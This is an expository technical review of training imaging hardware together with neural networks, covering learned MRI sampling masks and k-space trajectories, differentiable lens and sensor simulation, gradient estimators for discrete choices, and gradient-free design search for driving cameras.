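# Training an image acquisition process together with a neural network: methods, evidence and inductive biases

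## Image acquisition as a trainable part of the model

Joint optimisation of image acquisition and neural networks means designing an imaging system, such as a camera or a medical scanner, together with the neural network that processes its measurements. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and calculates a loss, a number that grows with the error in the outputs. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Usually, training adjusts only the weights. Joint optimisation extends these corrections to the acquisition process, which covers everything between the scene or body and the network's input: illumination, optics or scanner settings, sampling, noise and processing.

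*Physics vs. Learned Priors* (Klinghoffer, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2022) surveys cameras designed this way for photography, depth measurement, object detection and microscopy. Other work applies the same approach to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Cameras and MRI scanners have little hardware in common, but both have a series of settings that somebody has to choose.

### From a scene to an image file

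A lens collects the light from each point in a scene and focuses it on the sensor, but never perfectly. Each point becomes a small patch, whose shape is the lens's point-spread function (PSF). The image on the sensor is the sum of these patches, which is a convolution of the scene with the PSF. The PSF also varies with the colour of the light and the distance of the object, so a simple lens that focuses green light from one metre away will blur both red light and the background.

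A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, one per pixel, that convert light into electrical charge regardless of its colour. To record colour, cameras usually have a mosaic of coloured filters over the pixels, called the colour filter array (CFA), as Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mobile Computational Photography*. Most cameras use the arrangement that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975, in which half the pixels are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each pixel records one of the three colours, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Chakrabarti (2016) points out in *Learning Sensor Multiplexing Design through Back-propagation* that the filters absorb part of the light, which means a noisier picture or a longer exposure. The gaps between pixels of the same colour also produce false patterns, which most makers of consumer cameras suppress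 by blurring the image slightly before it reaches the sensor.

Noise also enters at this stage. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources: shot noise from the physics of light, thermal noise in the pixels, and read noise from the circuitry. Phones are affected most because their small apertures collect less light, about a hundredth of what a typical DSLR (a larger camera with interchangeable lenses) collects, according to Delbracio and colleagues. The electronics then round each reading to one of a limited number of levels, typically 1,024 on a phone.

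The result is raw data, a grey mosaic that looks little like a photograph. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), turns it into a picture within milliseconds. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa et al., 2022) describes the ISP as seven steps: subtract the sensor's constant offset, fill in the missing colours (demosaicing), balance the colours for the lighting, correct hue and saturation, sharpen, remove noise, and adjust the brightness curve. Many of these steps have several standard algorithms, and swapping the algorithms in just three steps produced twelve different pictures from each raw recording. The processing also loses information, so nobody can recover the exact raw values from a finished picture.

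### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner has no lens and never records a picture directly. Its magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body, a radio pulse tips their magnetisation sideways, and receiver coils pick up the faint signal that follows. That signal comes from the whole slice of tissue at once. To tell one place from another, the scanner applies magnetic field gradients, which shift the phase of the signal by an amount that depends on position. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, derive what the scanner then receives at time t:

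s(t) = ∫ m(r) e^(−i2πk(t)·r) dr

Here m(r) is the magnetisation at position r, which is the image the doctor wants, and k(t) is a location in k-space that the gradients change over time. The formula is a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each location in k-space corresponds to one pattern, and a reading there gives that pattern's strength and offset. Readings near the centre describe the broad patterns, which contribute most of the contrast, and readings near the edge describe fine detail. When the scanner has filled k-space, an inverse Fourier transform gives the image.

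Filling k-space is slow because the scanner can collect only a few lines after each pulse. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), which released a large public collection of raw scans, gives the settings of a routine knee protocol: a grid of 320 by 320 points, four lines per pulse, and 2.2 to 3 seconds between pulses. Collecting all 320 lines therefore takes 80 pulses, or roughly three to four minutes, and a typical knee examination in the collection consists of five such sequences. A scanner that collected only 80 of the 320 lines would finish each sequence in a minute or less. This shorter scan has an acceleration factor of 4, the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number taken.

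Leaving out lines damages the image in ways that depend on which lines are missing. Without the outer part of k-space, the image loses resolution. If the scanner skips lines at regular intervals throughout k-space, the inverse Fourier transform produces overlapping, shifted copies of the body, an effect called aliasing. Random gaps produce artifacts closer to noise, which software can remove more easily. The choice of which measurements to take is called the sampling pattern, or mask, and it is the main setting that researchers have tried to learn in MRI.

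Reconstruction means recovering the image from the incomplete data. Many different images agree with the readings, so the software needs a reason to prefer one of them. Çukur and colleagues write the task as finding the image m that minimises

‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m)

where d is the measured data and A stands for what the scanner does to an image (coil sensitivities, Fourier transform, sampling pattern). The first term therefore penalises any image that would have produced different readings. Ψ penalises images that look implausible, and λ sets how much that counts. Classical methods used a hand-written Ψ, for instance one that favours images with few sharp edges. Newer methods let a neural network learn from past scans what plausible images look like. Computed tomography (CT) sets a similar problem with X-rays: the scanner records the body's shadow from many angles, a computer works back to the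 slice, and with fewer angles prior knowledge has to fill the gaps.

### One loss for the device and the network

Both devices fit the same formula. If x is the object and y the measurement,

y = noise(f(x; θ))

The function f describes what the lens, the filters or the gradients do to the object, θ (theta) collects the settings that a designer can change, and "noise" adds the random errors of the detector. This is the forward model: it predicts the measurement from the object. In a camera θ might hold the curvature of the lens and the colour of each filter; in MRI, the sampling pattern. The task network g, with weights φ (phi), takes y and produces an answer, which a loss L compares with the right answer t. That may be the image x itself, if the task is reconstruction, or a label such as "tumour". Joint optimisation then looks for

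min over θ and φ of E[ L( g(y; φ), t ) ]

E denotes the average loss over all objects the system might image, which in practice is computed over a training set. Ordinary training solves the same problem with θ held constant.

Gradient-based training can adjust θ only if every step from θ to the loss is smooth enough to differentiate. For example, changing the thickness of a simulated lens at one point changes the PSF, which changes the pixel values, then the network's output, then the loss. The chain rule multiplies these rates of change into a single number, the gradient, whose sign shows whether to increase or decrease the thickness. This works well for lens shapes, which vary continuously. Choosing a colour filter or a line of k-space is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, so training usually relaxes it into a graded choice.

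Training also needs limits on θ. With no limit on the number of samples, the best sampling pattern would take all of them, and if training could adjust the sensor's noise, it would reduce it to zero. Bahadir, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI*, therefore add a penalty for every point of k-space that the scanner samples. A lens design must be manufacturable. Sitzmann, Diamond and colleagues, in *End-to-end Optimization of Optics and Image Processing* (2018), restrict one type of lens to smooth shapes that a diamond-turning machine can cut, and perturb the simulated surface by up to 20 nanometres during training so that the design tolerates small manufacturing errors.

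*Learning to Sense for Driving* (Khan and Gauch, 2025) includes the lens, exposure and colour filters of a simulated camera in θ. The camera is for a car that has to label every pixel as road, pedestrian, sign and so on (semantic segmentation). The simulation blurs the image according to a few lens coefficients, scales its brightness by a factor between a quarter and four, applies the colour filters, adds shot and read noise, and rounds the values to between 8 and 10 bits. A network with fewer than half a million weights then labels the pixels, and a single segmentation loss trains the network together with the lens, exposure and filters.

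In such simulations, x is usually an existing photograph or archived scan, which the computer treats as the scene and measures again. Bahadir and colleagues, for example, start from finished brain images, compute their k-space and delete part of it. This practice, called retrospective undersampling, takes little effort and provides a perfect reference image, but the training omits any scanner flaws that are missing from the archive.

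### Why the usual order can fail

Engineers normally design the optics and then tune the image processing to suit them before anyone trains a network on the images. These early stages aim for images that look good to people, and Klinghoffer and colleagues trace even the Bayer pattern to the eye's sensitivity to red, green and blue. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* that an image signal processor designed on its own cannot adapt to what a later detection or segmentation network requires.

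The sequence has some advantages. One camera can serve many purposes, its maker can test it without knowing what they will be, and a person can look at the picture when something goes wrong. Processing images for the human eye can also help a network. Klinghoffer and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that Diamond and co-workers got worse results from networks that learned directly from raw data than from networks with an ISP in front of them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues also kept a processing stage, but made it small and trained it along with the vision network.

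Choosing an acquisition design for image quality can make classification worse, as a toy case shows. An object has two pixels, and a detector with noise of variance 1 can read only one of them. Objects belong to two equally common classes. Pixel 1 averages 0 in one class and 1 in the other, with variance 1 within each class. Pixel 2 has variance 4 and the same distribution in both classes. Reading pixel 2 allows a more accurate reconstruction of the object, as measured by mean squared error, but only reading pixel 1 helps identify its class.

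The first measure is image quality, defined as the total squared error over both pixels. If the software has no reading of a pixel, its best guess is the average, and the error equals the pixel's variance. That variance is 4 for pixel 2 and 1.25 for pixel 1, where 1 comes from the variance within each class and 0.25 from the difference between the class averages. If the detector reads a pixel of variance v, the best linear estimate leaves an error of v/(v + 1). These errors give the following totals.

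| The detector reads | Error left in pixel 1 | Error left in pixel 2 | Total error | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.56 | 4 | 4.56 | about 64% |
| Pixel 2 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.05 | 50% |

Measuring pixel 2 gives the better image, with less than half the error of measuring pixel 1. But pixel 2 contains no information about the class, so a classifier that receives it can only guess. A reading of pixel 1 averages 0 for one class and 1 for the other, with a variance of 2 within each class (1 from the objects, 1 from the noise). The best rule is to set the threshold at 0.5, which is 0.35 standard deviations from either average and gives the right class about 64% of the time. A detector with no noise would reach only 69%.

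So an engineer who first designs for the best image and then trains a classifier gets 50% accuracy, regardless of the classifier's size or training time. In the joint objective, θ is the detector's choice of pixel, and the best choice depends on the loss. Minimizing squared error leads to pixel 2, while minimizing classification error leads to pixel 1.

A measurement reduces squared error by capturing variation, whether or not that variation is relevant to the task. The two losses conflict here only because pixel 2 varies more than pixel 1. If pixel 2's variance had been below 1.25, both losses would have favored pixel 1, and designing for image quality would not have hurt the task. The conflict also depends on the detector being unable to read both pixels, since reading both would satisfy both tasks. Whether real cameras and scanners resemble this toy case is an empirical question that depends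 on how much a conventional measurement already reveals about the answer.

### Two kinds of built-in assumption

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favours some solutions before any data are seen. Every learning system needs such assumptions, because a finite set of examples does not determine the right output for a new one. In jointly trained imaging, the term covers two different things.

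One is the physics that the designer writes into the forward model. Sitzmann and colleagues assume that the lens blurs every part of the picture in the same way, which ignores the extra distortions towards the edges, and that read noise follows a bell curve. With such assumptions, the network doesn't have to learn optics from examples. Some designers also put known operators, steps whose formulas come from physics, inside the network itself. Wrong assumptions make the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose the software in the toy case is designed for noise of variance 1, so it multiplies each reading of pixel 2 by 0.8, the right factor for that noise. If the real detector has noise of variance 9, the error in pixel 2 is 5.92, which is worse than the error of 4 from ignoring the reading and guessing the average. The correct factor, 4/13, would have given an error of 2.77.

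The other kind of assumption concerns which information a learned acquisition discards. If training selects pixel 1 and drops pixel 2, the classifier never receives pixel 2. When the system is then used where only pixel 2 indicates the class, the classifier performs at chance, and retraining it on the new objects does not help because its input lacks the necessary information. A wrong noise level is far easier to correct, since an engineer can measure the real noise and update the software. How easily a learned acquisition can be changed also depends on the hardware, since a scanner can switch sampling patterns between patients but a lens's shape is fixed when it is made.

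The toy case suggests that a learned acquisition transfers poorly to new data, but Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025) argue the opposite for MRI in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*. They trained on one collection of brain scans, tested on another, and found that models with learned sampling patterns held up better than models with fixed ones. They also shifted the sampling positions at random during training to make the network more robust by relying less on any exact pattern. A toy detector loses everything it does not read, whereas an MRI pattern at moderate acceleration keeps the centre of k-space and much else that other images need.

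### Where the idea came from

Engineers paired optics with algorithms long before they trained the two together. In 1995 Dowski and Cathey added a specially curved plate to a lens so that near and far objects blurred alike, and a single filter could then sharpen the whole picture. From 2006 compressed sensing brought a similar pairing to MRI. The scanner takes fewer samples than classical theory requires, and an algorithm uses the regularity of medical images to fill in the rest. In both cases people chose the measurement using a principle they had worked out themselves.

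In 2016, Chakrabarti trained a camera's colour filters together with its demosaicing network, using simulated measurements from 568 photographs. Training could select a red, green or blue filter, or no filter, for each pixel in a repeating 8 by 8 block. Most pixels had colour filters early in training, but unfiltered pixels later replaced most of them, and the final pattern measured colour at only a few positions. This pattern was similar to one that Chakrabarti and co-workers had earlier designed by hand, and improved on it.

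Learned optics followed in 2018, when Sitzmann and colleagues backpropagated the loss to the surface of a lens. As a check, they first optimised a lens to focus a single colour, and it converged on something close to a Fresnel lens, the textbook answer. They then optimised for sharp colour pictures over a wide range of distances. The resulting lenses blurred the raw images in a way that a classical deblurring filter, with no neural network, could undo. The group also manufactured the lenses and took pictures through them.

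In 2019, Bahadir and colleagues took the corresponding step for MRI with LOUPE, which assigns each point of k-space a probability of being measured and trains these probabilities along with a reconstruction network. From the brain scans of 100 people, it learned a pattern that is dense near the centre of k-space, much like the patterns specialists already used, but with fewer samples far from the centre. LOUPE uses the same pattern for every patient, whereas *KELP* (Dhar, Gautam and Ravishankar, 2025) trains a network to predict a pattern for each scan from the low-frequency data collected at its start.

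Joint design is now common, and the debate has moved to when it helps. *Direct Kernel Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that joint design reaches better solutions than separate design, but adds that simulating light inside the training loop takes heavy computation. *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout* (2026) examines when a jointly designed system recognises objects better than one with an ordinary focusing lens, and by how much. For segmentation, the lens's contribution is disputed. Khan and Gauch attribute their largest gains to modelling the optics and learning the colour filters. According to *Beyond Bayer* (2026), which also concerns driving, reshaping the PSF cannot help a network that must label every pixel, and design effort should go into the filters.

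## How the acquisition is trained

Joint training adjusts a device's settings and the task network's weights together in many small steps. Each step simulates a measurement, runs the network on it and uses the loss to update both the settings and the weights. If the new settings exceed a limit, such as the number of samples that the scan time allows, the computer brings them back within it.

The backward pass computes how the loss changes with each acquisition setting, but it cannot pass gradients through a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to measure a line of k-space. The same problem arises with sensors that count whole photons and with the many camera simulators that return an image without gradients.

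### Learning which samples to take

LOUPE handles the yes-or-no choice of whether to measure each location by learning the probability of measuring it. *Deep-learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI* (Bahadir, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the sampling layer in full. Let α be the fraction of k-space that the scan is allowed to measure, for example a quarter at an acceleration factor of 4.

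1. Each location has one trainable number O, which can take any value. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns it into a probability: P = 1/(1 + e^(−5·O)).
2. The layer rescales the probabilities so that their average equals α. If the average P̄ is too high, it multiplies every P by α/P̄. If the average is too low, multiplying could push some probabilities above 1, so the layer instead shrinks every chance of skipping a location, 1 − P, by the factor (1 − α)/(1 − P̄).
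3. For each location the computer draws a random threshold u between 0 and 1. The location counts as measured if u is below P, which happens with probability P.
4. That comparison jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so a steep sigmoid replaces it: m = 1/(1 + e^(−200·(P − u))).
5. The computer multiplies the archived k-space data by m, applies the inverse Fourier transform, and passes the flawed image to the reconstruction network. The loss is the squared difference from the complete image.

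Suppose one location has P = 0.30. If the random threshold is 0.10, m is 1 to many decimal places, and a small change in P makes no difference. If the threshold is 0.29, m is 0.88, and raising P by 0.001 raises m by about 0.02. In any one draw, therefore, only the 2% or so of locations whose thresholds fall within about 0.01 of their probabilities produce a noticeable correction. These corrections are large enough to make up for their rarity, so over many draws m changes on average by as much as P does.

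The rescaling in step 2 replaced the earlier penalty on each sample. Bahadir and colleagues had to adjust the weight of that penalty by trial and error until the pattern had the desired size.

After training, a random draw from the probabilities gives the binary mask that a scanner can use. The mask has the intended number of samples only on average. If a scan has 320 lines and each is sampled with a probability of one quarter, the mask contains 80 lines on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. A more serious limitation is that the draws are independent, so LOUPE can learn to sample one region densely but cannot learn that two neighbouring samples are redundant. Zibetti, Knoll and Regatte (2021) criticise LOUPE for this in *Alternating Learning Approach for Variational Networks and Undersampling Pattern in Parallel MRI*. With several receiver coils, the distance between samples matters,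 and some of the best hand-designed patterns deliberately keep their samples apart.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators

Machine learning has a more general tool for random choices, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) tested against older estimators. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Probabilistic Mask Learning for Task-specific Undersampled MRI Reconstruction*, apply it to k-space. For a yes-or-no choice the formula is

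m = sigmoid( (log(P/(1 − P)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ )

where g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The sum inside the brackets is positive with probability exactly P, so the underlying decision is the same as LOUPE's. Only the smoothing differs, because LOUPE compares the probability itself with a threshold whereas Gumbel-softmax works with its log-odds. The temperature τ plays the part of LOUPE's slope. At a high temperature m takes values all over the range from 0 to 1, and near zero it is almost binary.

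The temperature τ trades bias against variance. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a smaller τ brings the average gradient close to the true effect of the discrete choice (low bias), but individual gradients scatter widely (high variance). Weber and colleagues start at 1, where the gradients are steadier, and lower the temperature to 0.03 by the end of training.

Whatever the temperature, a soft mask lets the network see things that a scanner never delivers, such as 88% of a reading. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using a hard mask in the forward direction and a soft one in the backward direction. *Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (2026), which selects k-space lines for each patient's scan, writes it as

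m = m_hard + π − sg(π)

Here m_hard contains only zeros and ones, π is a smooth version of the same choice, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a term that the backward pass treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel, so the network receives a binary mask. In the backward pass, m_hard and sg(π) contribute nothing, so only the gradient of π remains. This gradient is an approximation because it describes how the loss would change for a mask slightly different from the one the network received.

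Many methods now combine the two techniques by drawing a binary mask with Gumbel noise and sending gradients through a softened version of it. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), this combination gives up the guarantee that the gradient's bias vanishes as the relaxation sharpens, but avoids the steep trade-off between bias and variance. *NexOP* (Oved and Shimron, 2026) applies it to low-field MRI scanners, which repeat each measurement several times to overcome noise. The method learns a separate mask for each repetition, and the learned masks sample widely in the first repetition and progressively less in later ones.

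These methods also differ in how they keep to the budget. Oved and Shimron multiply all probabilities by one factor, which is simpler than LOUPE's rule but can produce values above 1 that need special handling. Weber and colleagues update the probabilities freely, then subtract the same amount from all of them and clip the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the total matches the budget. They begin with no restriction and tighten the budget gradually. For the final mask, they select exactly as many locations as the budget allows, taking those with the highest probabilities. Dhar and colleagues also rank locations this way during training, with a straight-through gradient. *SIMPLE* (2022) derives an estimator for choosing exactly k items from a set. The estimator sends gradients through each item's exact probability of selection, and has lower bias and variance than straight-through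 Gumbel-softmax.

None of these methods has replaced the others in MRI. *Frequency Error-Guided Under-sampling Optimization for Multi-Contrast MRI Reconstruction* (2026) still uses LOUPE's combination of sigmoids and uniform noise.

### Paths through k-space

Bahadir and colleagues acknowledge that LOUPE largely ignores how practical a pattern is to run on a scanner. A scanner reads k-space along continuous paths, so scattered single points suit only some kinds of scan, chiefly three-dimensional ones in which each point represents a whole line seen end-on. For ordinary two-dimensional scans, the researchers make the trainable numbers along each line share one value, so that LOUPE selects complete lines. Another approach trains the path itself instead of using straight lines.

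The scanner moves through k-space using its magnetic field gradients. *Real-Time Gradient Waveform Design for Arbitrary k-Space Trajectories* (2025) gives the position k(t) as the gradient accumulated up to time t, multiplied by a constant. The gradient's strength therefore determines the speed of the path, and the gradient's rate of change, called the slew rate, determines the path's acceleration. Hardware limits both. The path cannot turn a sharp corner at full speed because no coil can change the gradient field instantaneously.

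Radhakrishna and Ciuciu (2023), in *Jointly Learning Non-Cartesian k-Space Trajectories and Reconstruction Networks*, train k-space trajectories with a method called PROJeCTOR. In two dimensions, a scan consists of 16 curves with 512 points each, and training can move every point. This needs no relaxation because the reading at k is a sum over the image weighted by e^(−i2πk·r), which varies smoothly with k. Its derivative with respect to k is the Fourier transform of the image multiplied by −i2πr. The points no longer lie on a grid, so the simulator uses the non-uniform fast Fourier transform, a fast approximation for arbitrary positions.

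Left alone, training would produce curves that no scanner can follow. Two earlier methods, PILOT and BJORK, add a penalty to the loss for every point at which the speed or acceleration exceeds its limit. Radhakrishna and Ciuciu point out that somebody must tune the weight of each penalty, that the extra gradients pull the path away from what is best for the image, and that even then the final path may break the limits. PROJeCTOR takes a step using only the reconstruction loss, then projects the result back onto the set of permitted paths:

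K_new = Π( K − η∇L )

K holds all the points, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which the program computes in 50 iterations. In a benchmark with a small network, a training step took 3.16 seconds with projection and 2.25 seconds with a penalty.

To isolate the effect of projection, they trained three-dimensional paths with a penalty and with projection in the same framework. Reconstruction was best with no hardware limits and got worse as the penalty weight increased. At the smallest weight that produced a path within the limits, the curves had lost much of their flexibility, whereas the projected curves stayed close to the unrestricted ones. The projected paths also run the hardware near its maximum slew rate almost everywhere, which the PILOT and BJORK paths do not. In the two-dimensional comparison, PROJeCTOR gained 3 to 4 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) over both,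 reducing the squared error by at least half. PILOT and BJORK also differ from PROJeCTOR in other ways, so the three-dimensional experiment is better evidence for the effect of projection itself.

### From a glass surface to a blur

A lens or phase mask (a thin plate with an uneven surface) acts by delaying light. Compared with air, glass of thickness h and refractive index n shifts the phase of light with wavelength λ by

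φ = 2π(n − 1)h / λ

To compute the PSF, the simulator follows the wave from a single point of light to the aperture, applies the delay at each position, and propagates the wave to the sensor. If a lens focuses the light on the sensor and a plate in the aperture adds the delay φ, the propagation is a Fourier transform, and the PSF is

PSF = |F{ A · e^(iφ) }|²

where A is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside. The program repeats this for several colours and convolves the scene with each PSF. Every step is differentiable, so the loss can reach the thickness at each position.

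An aperture with two tiny openings illustrates such a correction. A plate of thickness h covers one opening, and each opening alone would give a brightness of 1 at the centre of the sensor. Together they give 2 + 2cos φ, where φ is the phase delay from the plate. For green light of 550 nanometres and glass of index 1.5, a plate 275 nanometres thick delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle, and the brightness is 2. The derivative of the brightness with respect to h is negative here, so if a brighter centre lowers the loss, training makes the plate thinner. Removing 10 nanometres raises the brightness to 2.11.

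For thick lenses with several elements, simulators usually trace rays. They send many rays from one point of the scene, refract them at each surface, and record where they land, which gives the PSF. The landing positions vary smoothly with the curvature and spacing of the surfaces, and so do the pixel values if each ray spreads its energy over neighbouring pixels. *Recovery-Oriented Optical System Design Based on Fisher Information* (2026) combines ray tracing, image formation and the design objective in one chain of calculations, so that gradients reach the surface parameters directly. Because a lens has relatively few parameters and the objective is smooth, the paper uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and converges quickly.

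Ray tracing does not model diffraction, and according to *DiffRayve* (2026), wave methods based on Fourier transforms rely on approximations that break down over a wide field of view. Recent simulators therefore combine ray and wave methods. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) released the code for one such simulator with *A Differentiable Ray-Wave Framework for Hybrid Refractive-Diffractive System Modeling and Optimization*.

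### Gradients through noise

Once light reaches the sensor, randomness enters. The number of photons that a pixel counts follows a Poisson distribution around its expected value a, and drawing a random whole number has no derivative. Haputhanthri, Seeber and Wadduwage (2022), in *Differentiable Microscopy for Content and Task Aware Compressive Fluorescence Imaging*, replace the draw with a bell-curve approximation:

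y = a + √a · z + r

Here z is a random number from the standard normal distribution and r is the read noise. The computer draws z and r first and then treats them as fixed, which makes the measurement y an ordinary function of a, with derivative 1 + z/(2√a). This is called the reparameterisation trick. If the expected count a is 100 photons and z = 1, y is 110 before read noise, and one more expected photon raises it by about 1.05. Read noise does not depend on the light, so it adds nothing to the derivative.

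The approximation is poor when very few photons arrive, so Haputhanthri and colleagues add a background of 10 photons to every pixel, which makes the simulated noise slightly stronger than the real noise. Without a noise model, training could settle on a design that captures almost no light, because a noiseless simulation can amplify a faint signal without amplifying any noise. With a noise model, training favors designs that collect more light, because the noise falls from 10% of the signal at 100 photons to 5% at 400.

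### Taking turns

Zibetti and colleagues avoid relaxations by updating the mask and the network in turn. With the network fixed, a search algorithm removes some samples from the mask and adds others, preferring locations where the reconstruction has large errors in k-space. It keeps the new mask only if the loss does not rise, and otherwise tries a smaller exchange. Then the mask stays fixed while the network trains for eight passes through the data, and the program discards the new weights if they are worse than the old ones. The search does not need a derivative of the mask, and because it evaluates whole masks, it can learn useful distances between samples.

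When Zibetti and colleagues turned off the checks, the error fell faster at first but later rose again, and reducing the network's learning rate did not prevent the rise.

Training the acquisition and the reconstruction in alternation is still common. Dhar and colleagues alternate between training a network that predicts the mask and training the reconstruction network. They guide the mask predictor with both the reconstruction error and reference masks from a separate search. *Scan-Adaptive Dynamic MRI Undersampling Using a Dictionary of Efficiently Learned Patterns* (2026) extends the scheme to moving images, using a set of patterns and one reconstruction network that has to work well with all of them.

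### Simulators without gradients

Realistic driving simulators and game engines can move a virtual camera, change its field of view or add a second one, which is hard to do with a differentiable lens model applied to archived photographs. Most of these simulators provide no gradients, however, so researchers train the perception network by gradient descent and search for the camera design by other methods.

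*DISeR* (Klinghoffer, Tiwary and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward. A second network, the camera designer, builds a camera rig for a self-driving car in up to six steps. At each step it decides whether to add a camera and chooses its position, angles and field of view. The simulator renders the rig's views, the perception network uses them to mark vehicles on a map seen from above, and the designer's reward is the map's accuracy. To test the final rig, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained new perception networks for it and for the six-camera rig of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. The predicted and true vehicle areas overlapped by 0.427 with the learned rig and 0.355 with the nuScenes rig, on a scale from 0 to 1.

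Training a network to propose cameras is slow when the camera has only a few settings. *TaCOS* (Yan and Dansereau, 2024) instead searches over the settings directly with a genetic algorithm. For a stereo camera that estimates distance, each generation contains five candidate designs. The algorithm keeps the best two and creates new ones by mixing the settings of the best three and changing them at random, while gradient descent continues to train the depth network. TaCOS converged in 2 minutes, against 67 minutes for DISeR on the same task. The final errors were similar, with TaCOS better on one measure and DISeR on the other. The test covered only two parameters, the distance between the cameras and their field of view, so it doesn't show that direct search is faster with more. TaCOS can also choose from a catalogue of existing sensors by varying width, height and pixel size freely, then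 substituting the nearest sensor on the list.

Both methods treat the camera as fixed once built, but a real camera adjusts its exposure from one frame to the next. A longer exposure reduces noise but increases motion blur, and a network cannot learn about the blur by backpropagation if the simulator has no gradients. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025) addresses this with a hybrid method called DF-Grad. The exposure network predicts a shutter time and gain for the next frame. A genetic algorithm then tries four settings that differ from the prediction by at most 5% of the allowed range, and the one that gives the best object detection becomes a target for the network. The network trains on both this target and the usual gradient from the detection loss, with the detection loss weighted seven times as heavily. A separate genetic search redesigns the lens, sensor and mounting position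 every 45 steps, so that each design is tested under a range of lighting.

In the simulated driving test, DF-Grad reached a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.325, compared with 0.310 when the genetic target was removed. Everything else stayed the same, so the modest gain can be attributed to the genetic target.

### Where training goes wrong

Gradient descent finds a design that small changes cannot improve, which need not be the best one. The two-opening example has this problem once it includes red light of 650 nanometres. If training maximises the combined brightness of the two colours, the best plate has zero thickness and gives a brightness of 8. Training that starts at 700 nanometres moves away from zero and stops at about 1,180 nanometres, where the brightness is 7.5. At that thickness both colours are nearly in step again, and any small change lowers the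 combined brightness. Real surfaces have thousands of heights that interact in this way.

Learned MRI paths suffer from the same problem. Radhakrishna and Ciuciu note that PILOT's paths barely moved from their starting shapes, and attribute this to inaccurate gradients from automatic differentiation of the non-uniform Fourier transform. PROJeCTOR uses a better approximation of those gradients and settles the overall shape of each curve before the detail. It first trains only one point in every 32 along the curve, then interpolates and refines the curve in five rounds of doubling. For masks, Zibetti and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training from three different patterns, one of them empty outside the centre of k-space. They obtained similar masks with the same error on test images. All three runs used the same pre-trained network, so they did not test the effect of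 a poorly initialised network.

The design's gradient passes through the network, whose weights are close to random early in training, so at that stage it carries little information about which measurements would be useful. The usual remedy is to train the network first. Haputhanthri and colleagues, whose microscope projects binary light patterns onto the specimen, train the reconstruction network alone for 12,150 passes through the data before the patterns may change. They begin to steepen the sigmoid that makes the patterns binary only later. They also train the patterns' spatial frequencies instead of the pixels, because training the pixels directly was unstable. DISeR pre-trains its perception network on 25,000 samples from random rigs. It also keeps recent observations in a buffer so that the network learns from several designs at once, which steadies its gradients while the rig keeps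 changing.

Even with a well-trained network, the gradients for the acquisition path can be noisy if each training step uses little data. PROJeCTOR averages over 64 images per step in two dimensions, but memory limits it to one volume per step in three. Radhakrishna and Ciuciu found the path's gradients extremely noisy in three dimensions, so they cut the path's learning rate to a fifth and left the network's unchanged.

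Memory is the harder limit for large designs, because the computer has to store intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. The three-dimensional version of PROJeCTOR needed graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, mostly for the reconstruction network, and even then it simulated only one receiver coil instead of the many in a real scanner. Radhakrishna and Ciuciu suggest moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor, or spreading the work over several graphics processors. The same limit applies in optics when structures are about as small as the wavelength and designers need to solve the full wave equations. In *Inverse design of large-scale freeform meta-optics by breaking the memory wall* (2026), the gradient for one tile of a flat lens, a grid of 1,040 by 1,040 by 125 cells, takes 37 gibibytes. The remedy is to simulate the lens tile by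 tile on graphics processors and assemble the results. On four threads of an ordinary processor, the 250 design steps would take an estimated 2.9 years.

A learned acquisition can also end up suited to one particular network, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Bahadir and colleagues replaced LOUPE's reconstruction network with a different one and obtained nearly identical masks and similar image quality, but they cautioned that more advanced networks might behave differently. *One Evaluation, Any Operating Point* (2026) found a large difference between two kinds of network in three-dimensional MRI at an acceleration factor of 4. With a feed-forward network, which turns the measurement into an image in one pass and never checks the image against the data, the learned acquisition was 1.74 decibels worse than the standard pattern and gave better results on only 19 of 150 volumes.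 With a projection step that forces the image to agree with the measured data, the learned acquisition was 4.64 decibels better than the standard pattern and gave better results on all 150. The feed-forward network scored lower at a factor of 4 than at 8, so it was not making use of the additional samples, and a better choice of samples could hardly help it.

In that case, the remedy is to build the measured data into the reconstruction. For cameras, it is to let the network keep adapting. When Yan and colleagues froze JOCA's detector after training it on images from 350 random cameras, the detection score fell from 0.325 to 0.233. Continued adaptation ties the finished camera more closely to its detector, which matters little if the two always ship together. Designers who want one device to work with many networks can optimise it without a network. Weber and colleagues do this for MRI by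 optimising the mask against a plain inverse Fourier transform, which takes a few minutes for a whole dataset.

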